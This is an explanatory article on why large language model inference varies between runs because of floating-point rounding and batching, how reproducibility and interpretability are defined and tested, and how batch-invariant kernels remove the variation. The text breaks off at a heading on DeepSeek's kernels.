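# Deterministic and interpretable AI inference, and what each costs in capability

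## What deterministic and interpretable inference mean

Inference is running a trained model on an input to get an output, as when a credit model scores an application or a language model continues a text. Training has already set the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and inference only applies them. Inference is deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state (the state of any random-number generator used to pick among possible outputs) always give the same output, whatever else the machine is doing. It is interpretable if a person can follow, predict and check how the output comes about. Customers and regulators often ask for both together, but a system can have either without the other, and the two involve different trade-offs. Both are especially hard to achieve in large language models.

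### One request, from prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. When a prompt arrives, the software splits it into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, each layer has two parts. Attention mixes information between positions, by adding to each token's vector a weighted sum of material from that token and the ones before it. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write (leaving out a rescaling step) as

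$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

Here $h_0$ stands for the initial vectors, $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_k$ for the vectors partway through layer $k$, after its attention part. A forward pass is one run through all the layers.

From the last position's final vector the model computes the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token; this is what "temperature 0" means. At higher temperatures the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of a whole answer $Y$ to a prompt $X$ is therefore a product over steps, as in *PrefillShare*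 (2026):

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

Every factor depends on all the tokens before it ($y_{<t}$), so one changed token alters the input to every later step.

A server modifies these steps to avoid wasting work. Attention needs two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token, and these do not change once computed. So the server first processes the whole prompt in a single parallel pass (prefill) and stores the keys and values in a KV cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time (decode), computing keys and values only for the newest token. It also runs many users' requests together. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes continuous batching, in which a finished request can leave the batch and a waiting one can enter it at every step. According to *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026),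 a server may also split a long prompt into chunks, reuse cached values from another request that began with the same words, or discard cached values when memory runs short and compute them again later.

On paper none of this affects the answer. On a real processor it can, because of rounding.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Sums are rounded to fit this format, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, illustrates this with decimal numbers of three significant digits. In that format, 1230 + 23.4 is rounded from 1253.4 to 1250, and adding another 23.4 gives 1273.4, which is rounded to 1270.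 If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is 46.8, which fits, and 1230 + 46.8 is 1276.8, which is rounded to 1280.

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). The post sums one list of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

A forward pass consists largely of such sums, many of them with thousands of terms. A graphics processor divides each sum among its cores and then combines the partial sums. The program that does this, called a kernel, may divide the work differently when the batch is larger or the processor is a different model. In language-model inference, two runs of the same request differ mostly because the server is handling different requests alongside it, which can change the batch size and therefore the order of the additions. Random variation in which core finishes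 first is commonly blamed, but it is mostly not the cause. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one processor and got the same bits every time.

The three-digit example is close to the precision of BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models, which stores seven bits of fraction, or between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16 depends on the order of addition, while a 32-bit format gives the same bits in either order for these numbers.

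A slightly different logit usually doesn't change the output, because the same token still ranks first, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of runs shown by Yuan and colleagues, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picked a different word in each run, and the texts diverged from there. Temperature 0 therefore removes deliberate randomness but does not remove rounding differences. Across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, the greedy accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. This is the most dramatic figure in the study, but it comes from a very small test in which each problem is worth over three points. On MATH500, a larger set,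 the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

### Three strengths of reproducibility

How much of this matters depends on what has to stay the same. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism requires two outputs to match in every bit. Distributional reproducibility allows individual answers to differ as long as their frequencies stay steady. If a model answers "yes" to a question in 70% of runs today, it should do so in about 70% of runs tomorrow on another machine. Semantic stability requires only that the meaning, or the answer to the task, stay the same.

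| Strength | What must agree | What stays fixed | What may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwise | Every bit of the output | Weights, prompt, decoding settings, sampler state, hardware, software versions | Server load, batching, cache history |
| Distributional | Frequencies over many runs | Weights, prompt, decoding settings, software versions | Sampler state, hardware, server load |
| Semantic | Meaning, or the task's answer | Weights and the sense of the prompt | Wording of the prompt, sampler state, hardware, server load |

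Joshi and colleagues count random sampling as incompatible with bitwise determinism, but Qin and colleagues treat the choice of token as a deterministic function of the logits and the sampler state, so two sampled runs that start from the same state must also match bit for bit. The second definition seems more useful because it separates sampling randomness, which an operator chooses and can record, from unintended differences in rounding.

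The weakest goal is often much easier to reach than the strictest. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring the two separately, with one agreement rate for raw output strings over repeated runs and another for the answers extracted from them. In the workloads of *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), output strings differed about 1% to 7% of the time, yet over 99% of outputs agreed when a language model judged whether two answers were equivalent. The second figure depends on how accurately the model judged equivalence. It also may not hold for long chains of reasoning, where an early change of wording can lead to a different answer, as the AIME'24 result shows.

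Prompts that seem identical can also differ in the tokens the model receives. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard prompt template of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, inserts the current date. Tests that ran past midnight therefore gave the model different tokens under nominally identical settings. As a result, outputs appeared to diverge between processor types on up to 37.6% of prompts, in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no divergence. With a hosted model, the customer may not control the weights either. Joshi and colleagues point out that a provider can switch to a new version of a model while keeping the old name.

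None of the three strengths implies that the output is correct. A server that answered "7" to every question would be fully deterministic. Qin and colleagues state that a system can satisfy their definition while computing the wrong logits.

### Grades of interpretability

Interpretability has no such clear test. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the word covers several distinct ideas and that anyone making a claim about interpretability should define it first. It helps to distinguish four grades of interpretability.

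At the highest level, a person can simulate the whole model by working through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. Whether this is possible depends more on the model's size than on its type. Lipton holds that a very long rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) accordingly counts its decision trees as simulatable only if their depth is limited. The size of a tree can mean either the number of branches or the length of the path to one answer. In a tree with thousands of branches, that path may be ten questions long, so a person could work through any single case without understanding the whole tree.

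At the next grade down, each part of a model has a meaning, even if the whole is too large to hold in mind. Lipton's example is a decision-tree node that corresponds to the description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that simulatable models also meet this standard, because the grades are nested. A part's meaning can depend on the model's other inputs, though. In a linear model, the weight that ties vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include age. Ordinary neural networks mostly fall short of this grade. Barez and colleagues describe single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, possibly because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

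The third grade is an explanation of a single decision. For an image classifier, this might be a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if changed, though Lipton warns that moving one pixel may produce a very different map. For a language model, it might be a circuit, a part of the network's computation that researchers trace for one prompt. Such explanations can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates explanations that only reproduce the model's outputs from those whose steps match the model's own. Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants because of their postcode, but the explanation gives low income as the reason. If poor applicants live in those postcodes, the explanation will predict the rejections very well but still be false, because a faithful explanation has to describe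 the computation the model performs.

At the lowest grade, a person can read only the model's output. Testers can still learn a lot from outputs, with little effort and at scale, but Barez and colleagues stress that two models that behave identically on a test may work in radically different ways, and one may rely on a brittle shortcut. Publishing the weights does not by itself lift a model out of this grade, because anyone can inspect the numbers but they aren't labelled with what they do.

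### Why neither property implies the other

Suppose a bank decides loan applications by three rules, applied in order: refuse anyone who missed two payments in the past year, approve loans below a quarter of annual income, and refuse the rest. This system is deterministic because the same application always gets the same answer, and fully interpretable because any applicant can check that answer by hand.

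Now let the bank replace the third rule with a coin toss and write down how each coin fell. The same application, submitted twice, may get two answers. Yet the procedure is as readable as before: "neither of the first two rules applied, and the coin came up tails" is a complete and faithful account of a refusal. (If the bank feeds the recorded toss back in as part of the input, the system becomes repeatable again. Seeded sampling in language models works on the same idea.)

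An experiment by Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the other two cases. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times, at temperature 0, to Qwen3-235B, an open language model with 235 billion parameters. With kernels that add in a fixed order regardless of the batch, all thousand answers were identical. With ordinary kernels, the same weights gave 80 different answers. All thousand agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are correct, so at that point the answers were no longer bitwise identical but still meant the same thing. The network was equally opaque with both kinds of kernel, because even identical answers did not show how it arrived at them.

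### What each is for, and three kinds of cost

Determinism mainly helps people who need to repeat a run. Cooper and colleagues mention software teams, whose regression tests must distinguish real changes in behaviour from numerical noise; firms in finance, healthcare and law that must replay an exact response for an auditor; and developers who need to debug an agent or undo an agent's steps. An operator investigating a bad answer wants to reproduce it without recreating the server's traffic at the time.

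Replaying a refusal does little to help someone contest it, because the result is the same. Lipton suggests that an explanation helps with this only if its claims are falsifiable and the decision can be changed when they prove false. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for Canadian organisations, cites an early legal step in this direction, a right under Quebec's Law 25 to information about the factors behind a decision. Readable models also let people find errors that test scores miss. Lipton retells the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk. The data showed fewer deaths among them because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, and a triage system that relied on the model would have withdrawn that treatment.

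Making inference deterministic or interpretable can reduce speed, expressiveness or task performance, and arguments about a "trade-off" often conflate the three. Speed is the time and hardware needed to produce a given amount of output. Expressiveness is the range of input–output relations that a model of a given form and size can represent. Task performance is how well the model does its job, measured by prediction loss or benchmark score.

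Fixed-order arithmetic is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's unoptimised test, a batch of 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds by default and 55 seconds in deterministic mode, or 42 with a better attention kernel. The weights don't change, so the model can represent everything it could before. Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism harms reasoning and other abilities, but they compare greedy decoding with sampling, which is a separate choice from the order in which the server adds numbers.

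Building interpretability into a model usually reduces its expressiveness first. A concept bottleneck model, for example, must compute its output through a list of concepts that people chose in advance, and Barez and colleagues report that its accuracy suffers when the list omits something relevant. Whether lost expressiveness reduces performance depends on the task. The bank's three rules lose no accuracy if three rules are enough to predict who repays. According to the same survey, models with sparse connections lose accuracy as they become sparser but can recover it by growing larger, which takes more computing time.

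## Testing whether a running model is deterministic

The obvious test for determinism is to send the same request twice and compare the answers. If they differ and nothing else changed, the model is not deterministic. Matching answers are much weaker evidence, because the server may have processed the request the same way both times. A good test therefore varies what else the server is doing while it handles the request, and specifies exactly what must stay the same despite those changes.

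### A definition that a test can refute

Qin and colleagues supply such a statement. They fix a configuration $W$, which comprises the model's weights, its number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a computed value. Each time a request produces output, the engine emits a pair $(\ell, y)$: the exact bits of the logits and the token it chose from them. The request's view, $\mathrm{view}_r(T)$, is the sequence of its own pairs in one execution $T$, leaving out other requests and any steps in which it produced nothing. The system is deterministic if every two executions $T_1$ and $T_2$ under $W$, and every two requests $r_1$ and $r_2$ that have just entered them, satisfy

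$$
\begin{aligned}
& r_1.\mathrm{prompt} = r_2.\mathrm{prompt} \ \wedge\ r_1.\mathrm{sampler}_0 = r_2.\mathrm{sampler}_0 \\
& \Longrightarrow\ \mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \ \vee\ \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\preceq$ means "is an initial part of". In words, requests with equal prompts and equal sampler states must produce bitwise identical logits and the same tokens at every position that both runs reach. If one run has produced 40 tokens and the other 60, the 40 must match the first 40 of the 60. The definition does not require either run to finish.

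This standard is demanding because the guarantee must hold regardless of the server's current load and history, including any values cached from earlier requests. It also covers logits as well as text, because two runs may produce the same text despite numerical differences that would have changed the answer to another prompt.

Testing can refute determinism in this sense with a single mismatch but can never prove it, because a server can process a request in far more ways than anyone can try.

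### Four ways to disturb a request

Qin and colleagues built four tests, each varying something that a server normally changes automatically. They ran them in BF16 on one Nvidia H200 processor, using prompts of random tokens, and compared complete logit vectors bit by bit.

1. **Batch.** The testers run 32 prompts individually, then in batches of 2, 4 and 8 and in different orders, and compare the logits at the end of each prompt. This gives 296 comparisons.
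2. **Chunks.** They process 18 prompts of up to 32,768 tokens in one piece, then again with chunk limits of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, for 90 comparisons.
3. **Prefill against decode.** The engine generates a response one token at a time. A separate engine then receives the prompt plus successively longer parts of that response, and computes in one parallel pass the logits that the other engine reached step by step. Three prompts with 128 positions each give 384 comparisons.
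4. **Cache reuse.** The testers process a prompt from scratch, and again after another request has filled the cache with all or part of it. There are 14 comparisons, and where a case depended on reuse they checked the engine's count of cache hits to confirm it.

They applied these tests to vLLM and SGLang, two open-source inference engines. Both have a default mode and a mode for reproducible output, which vLLM's developers call batch-invariant and SGLang's call deterministic. The reproducible modes rely on batch-invariant kernels, whose order of addition does not depend on the batch. Each can use attention kernels from FlashAttention-3 (FA3) or kernels written in the Triton programming language. The table gives the number of bitwise matches.

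| Model | Engine and mode | Attention kernels | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Prefill–decode (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM default | FA3 | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM batch-invariant | FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM batch-invariant | Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang default | FA3 | 156 | 50 | 59 | 4 |
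| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang deterministic | FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang deterministic | Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM default | FA3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM batch-invariant | FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM batch-invariant | Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang default | FA3 | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang deterministic | FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
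| Gemma3-4B | SGLang deterministic | Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

On Llama3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, three of the four reproducible configurations matched every time. The fourth, SGLang with Triton kernels, passed the batch and chunk tests but matched only 3 of 384 pairs between prefill and decode. On Gemma3-4B, a smaller open model from Google, no configuration passed any of the four tests. Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues wrote to meet their own definition, matched all 784 pairs on both models. Because the same team designed the engine and the tests, an outside replication would be useful.

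The team traced some of the mismatches to their causes. Some of Gemma3's attention layers attend only to a recent window of tokens. FA3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether it must enforce that window, and the result also affects how it divides up the sums. A long request can therefore change the arithmetic for a short one in the same batch. SGLang's Triton kernels use different numerical methods for prefill and decode, which is consistent with the score of 3 in 384.

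Qin and colleagues do not call these mismatches bugs. Each result can be an acceptable rounding of the same formula, and a kernel that is unaffected by the batch may still be affected by chunking or cache reuse. An operator who fixes the chunk size and disables caching may never see some of these mismatches. This argument seems weaker for the batch comparisons, since vLLM's mode is called batch-invariant. On Gemma3-4B, that mode mismatched in 103 of 296 batch comparisons with FA3 and in 54 with Triton. Anyone who depends on such a mode should test it with their own model and kernels.

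Engine developers' own tests can be much narrower. *CoRun* (2026) describes vLLM's test harness for batch invariance, which runs 32 prompts one at a time and then together in one batch, using seeded sampling and generating at most 8 tokens per prompt. It compares the log-probability of every sampled token as well as the text, which makes it more sensitive than you might expect from such short outputs. But it varies only the batch, so an engine could pass it and fail the other three tests.

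### Why load matters more than racing cores

When a kernel uses an atomic add, each core adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as that result is ready, so the order in which cores finish can affect the sum. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic adds. A batch normally has enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones, and when programmers do split a sum across cores, they can combine the parts in a fixed order.

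Batch size changes the order of addition even without a race condition. The lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, where each result was a sum of 4,096 terms of magnitude up to about a million. Rerunning the script gives the same discrepancy, so it isn't random. It still looks random to a customer of a shared server, because the batch size depends partly on how many requests from other customers arrive at the same time.

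This explains why the lab's thousand answers about Richard Feynman came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The batch-invariant kernels that removed this variation also run on many cores at once.

On some machines, output can vary even when a request runs alone. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports this on an Nvidia H100 with the default attention kernels, which come from Nvidia's cuDNN library. The open model Qwen3-8B was given one exam question and generated 320 tokens greedily at batch size 1. Repeated runs produced two or three distinct texts, depending on the serving scheme. With cuDNN attention switched off, the logits and texts were identical in every bit. A tester should therefore first run one request alone several times. If those runs disagree, a mismatch in the four tests is weak evidence about the effects of batching, chunking or caching.

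### From a rounding error to a different text

In the H100 experiment, one pair of texts diverged at step 280, where a logit of 24.625 became 24.5 and two tokens swapped ranks. This is the smallest rounding difference BF16 can express at that size, because its seven fraction bits put neighbouring values between 16 and 32 0.125 apart. A change of 0.125 in one logit changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of $e^{0.125} \approx 1.133$.

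The near-tie between "know" and "have" that Yuan and colleagues recorded fits this arithmetic. The ratio of the two words' probabilities was 1.133 in one run and practically 1 in the other, so a single rounding step can eliminate a lead of about 13%.

For most tokens, the top candidate leads by enough that small numerical differences are unlikely to change the choice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors, models and batch sizes, and found that numerical variation was significant for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. The variation was similar in size across models. If a model's answers change often, the cause is therefore more likely to be many close choices or long answers than unusually large numerical variation.

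Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how long two runs of the same request produce identical tokens. They ran 350 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and kept the outputs as a reference. Then they sent the same requests at six per second, so that the server batched them, and fixed every output at 512 tokens. The number of tokens before the first difference was often in the hundreds, and some outputs matched throughout. The number of matching tokens between the first and second differences was close to zero for most requests.

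After the first difference, the runs rarely match again. But the near-zero second span overstates how much the meaning changes, because the measure compares tokens at the same position. One extra word near the start shifts everything after it and can break the match even if the rest of the text is the same.

A small chance of a flip at each token adds up over a long answer. If the chance is $p$ per token, and independent from one token to the next, two runs agree on all $N$ tokens with probability

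$$P(\text{all agree}) = (1-p)^N$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $N = 1000$ this is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so a flip rate of 0.1% leaves a 37% chance that two 1,000-token answers are identical. The chance is 90% at 100 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 at 10,000 tokens. Real flips cluster where the top candidate tokens score almost equally, but this need not change the result much. If ten of the thousand tokens each have a 10% chance of flipping and the others have none, the average rate is still 0.1% and the chance that the answers are identical is 35%.

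Test length matters for the same reason. A test that generates 32 answers of 8 tokens covers at most 256 tokens. At a flip rate of 0.1% per token, it would find a difference in the text only about 23% of the time. Comparing logits avoids this problem because they usually change long before the text does.

Some of these changes affect the actions a system takes. Qi and colleagues tried 188 queries from a benchmark in which a model must call outside software, and changing the batch shape altered the generated function call in two of them. That rate is low, but an agent that makes thousands of calls would encounter such changes regularly.

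### How far scores and lengths spread

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark results. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two processor types (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two processor counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They repeated the runs in BF16, FP16 (a 16-bit format with 10 bits of fraction) and FP32 (a 32-bit format with 23 bits of fraction). The table shows results for a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers, and an ordinary chat model. The length figure is the standard deviation of length across settings, calculated for each question and then averaged over all questions.

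| Model and test | Format | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Standard deviation of length (tokens) | Questions with differing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 100% |
| | FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 | 100% |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | BF16 | 1.04 | 2,774 | 99.6% |
| | FP16 | 1.12 | 2,090 | 86.0% |
| | FP32 | 0.12 | 139 | 5.8% |
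| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | BF16 | 0.94 | 124 | 77.6% |
| | FP16 | 0.34 | 41 | 36.0% |
| | FP32 | 0.13 | 3 | 9.2% |

The paper's abstract describes the largest figures as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a 9,000-token difference in length, but both are standard deviations, so the gaps between the extremes are wider. Across the six A100 settings, the reasoning model's BF16 score on AIME'24 ranged from 36.7% to 53.3% (11 to 16 problems out of 30), so a researcher who ran the test once could have reported either score.

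FP32 made the scores more stable but not visibly more accurate. Those six BF16 scores average 45.6%, against 43.3% in FP32, and the MATH500 averages are 86.7% in BF16 and 86.8% in FP32. Inference in FP32 was still not fully deterministic, since a few percent of MATH500 questions produced differing outputs.

Averaging over many runs also makes a benchmark score more reliable, though it doesn't help reproduce a particular answer. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME'24 problem from the same model in BF16, the mean score had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across the six A100 settings. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation fell to 0.37 points.

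Yuan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's BF16 outputs on MATH500 first diverged after 38 tokens on average, while Gond and colleagues commonly saw hundreds of matching tokens with the same model. The two studies used different prompts and also compared outputs differently. Yuan and colleagues recorded the earliest divergence among 12 runs on varied hardware, while Gond and colleagues compared two runs. Yuan and colleagues also varied the type and number of processors, which Qin and colleagues' definition holds fixed as part of $W$. A system could therefore meet that definition on every machine and still give different scores on different machines.

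### Testing a model behind an API

Customers of a hosted model cannot set the batch size or inspect the kernels, so they can test for determinism only by repeating requests and comparing the answers. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, ran this test in October 2026 on seven commercial models, each reached through two routes. The 70 prompts asked whether public documents on blood glucose meters met a given requirement. Each answer had to contain a label such as "Satisfied", a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki sent every prompt five times a day on two days, requesting temperature 0 and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted them. The table gives, for the first day, the number of prompts (out of 70) on which the five answers were not all the same.

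| Model | Routes | Label differed | Cited passages differed | Any part of the output differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI API / Azure | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI API / Azure | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude API / Bedrock | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude API / Bedrock | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude API / Bedrock | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 |
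| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini API / Agent Platform | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini API / Agent Platform | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 |

No service reproduced all its outputs, but for most deployments in the table the likely cause is random sampling rather than rounding. Eight of the 14 deployments rejected temperature 0 and ran with their default sampling. The four Google deployments accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 and without reasoning tokens, so its results come closest to a test of unintended variation. The same version of the model varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's API and on 2 through Amazon's Bedrock, which suggests that the serving system caused the difference.

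Suzuki checked this with an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a single machine running vLLM. With eight simultaneous senders and batch invariance off, outputs varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and labels varied on 5. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. These results do not necessarily contradict the failures that Qin and colleagues found on Gemma3-4B, because Suzuki used a different Gemma model and compared texts, which can match when logits do not. Suzuki also found that outputs changed with the engine's scheduling settings, as expected of an engine that fails the chunk test.

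A short trial can miss slow changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave stable labels within each day, but overnight one label changed through one route and two changed through the other, under the same model name. The probability that two of its outputs differed was 0.01 to 0.09 within a day and 0.18 to 0.52 across days. A trial with few prompts can also miss unstable labels. Even if no label changes in 70 prompts, the true share of prompts with unstable labels could be as high as 4.2%, at 95% confidence.

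Where a provider returns log-probabilities, the customer has a cheaper and more sensitive test. A one-letter request costs almost nothing, and the log-probabilities can reveal numerical variation even when the output text stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that the values GPT-4.1 returned for the prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks of repeated requests. The test cannot identify the source of the variation, since a different batch or a different processor could produce the same fluctuation.

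## Making the arithmetic independent of server load

A graphics processor is fast because many cores work at once, so kernel programmers try to keep all of them busy. This is easy with a large batch, because each core can compute whole sums. When a small batch has fewer sums than there are cores, as it may, a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. Splitting saves time but changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding.

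Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels avoid this by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size. The order may still depend on the model or the request, such as the length of its text. Most operations in a forward pass need no change because they treat each number separately. A transformer has three operations that combine many numbers. From easiest to hardest to make batch-invariant, they are RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

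### RMSNorm and matrix multiplication

RMSNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the next part of a layer uses it. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and learned weights $w$, it computes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i\, w_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

The only reduction is the sum of squares. The lab's fix gives each row (one token's vector) to a single core, which computes the whole sum. If there are more rows than cores, each core takes several rows, and the order of addition within a row stays the same. If there are fewer, some cores sit idle, which the lab suggests accepting because a small batch finishes quickly anyway. A programmer who can't accept the idle cores could split every row in the same way at all batch sizes, which would make large batches somewhat slower.

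Each entry in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. The kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core, so the number of tiles limits how many cores can work at once. A 1,024 × 1,024 output with tiles of 128 × 128 has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy every core of a large processor. In that case, ordinary libraries also divide the terms of each sum among cores, which is called split-K.

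The choice of hardware instruction can also change the order of addition. Tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction, have instructions for several tile sizes, and each may add numbers in a different order. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so a fast library switches to a smaller one. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

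The batch-invariant version of matrix multiplication uses one tile size and one instruction for all shapes and never splits the sum. It performed about 20% worse than cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, with much of the loss at very small batches. The loss is limited because one dimension of the output matrix equals the width of the model's vectors, so there are usually plenty of tiles even when the batch is small.

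A single configuration is stricter than necessary, because only the order of additions within each sum has to stay fixed. Vosti, by Qin and colleagues, sets each layer's tile sizes from the dimensions of its weights, which never change with load. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes tile settings that change with batch size on some Nvidia processors. This can be safe if each sum still adds its terms in the same steps when the tiles change shape.

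### Attention

Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and the server may process those tokens in pieces. The thousandth token may go through the model together with the 999 before it, or alone with those 999 already in the cache. The server has to add the terms in the same order in both cases.

One difficulty is that an attention kernel can divide the same sequence into different blocks depending on how many of its tokens are already cached. For example, a kernel might read keys and values in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens (32 + 32 + 16) and two for the new ones (32 + 16). If all 128 tokens were new, it would use four full blocks. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before the kernel starts fixes this, because the kernel then always reads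 one continuous sequence.

The other difficulty is that attention kernels often have to split the sum over the cached tokens during decode. Each request adds only one token, so there are few independent sums to share among the cores, and a request with a long cache could occupy one core for a long time while other cores wait. The usual method calculates how many pieces would keep the processor busy and divides the tokens evenly. With 1,000 cached tokens and four pieces, each core gets 250. On a busier server, two pieces of 500 might be enough, which would change the order of addition.

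Always using four pieces doesn't solve the problem. If the server processes token 1,000 as part of a chunk that ends at token 1,200, the kernel divides the 1,200 tokens into four pieces of 300. The sum for token 1,000 is then split into pieces of 300, 300, 300 and 100 instead of four pieces of 250.

Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces and lets their number vary. With pieces of 256, the 1,000 tokens are always cut after tokens 256, 512 and 768, whatever the load, which leaves 232 in the last piece. In the chunk that runs to token 1,200, token 1,000 still uses three full pieces and the first 232 positions of the fourth, because attention ignores later tokens. When decode adds a token, the last piece grows to 233 and the first three stay the same.

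The scheduler, which decides what the processor works on next, also has to divide prompts only at these cuts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), in which SGLang's developers describe their deterministic mode, gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens, pieces of 2,048 tokens and a limit of 8,192 tokens per step. By default, the scheduler would take the whole first prompt and fill the step with 2,192 tokens of the second. That cut falls 144 tokens into the second piece, and a first prompt of a different length would move it. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048 and leaves the rest for the next step. With FlashAttention-3 kernels, it never splits the sum, so the scheduler doesn't need to align its cuts.

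### DeepSeek's two kernels with one order

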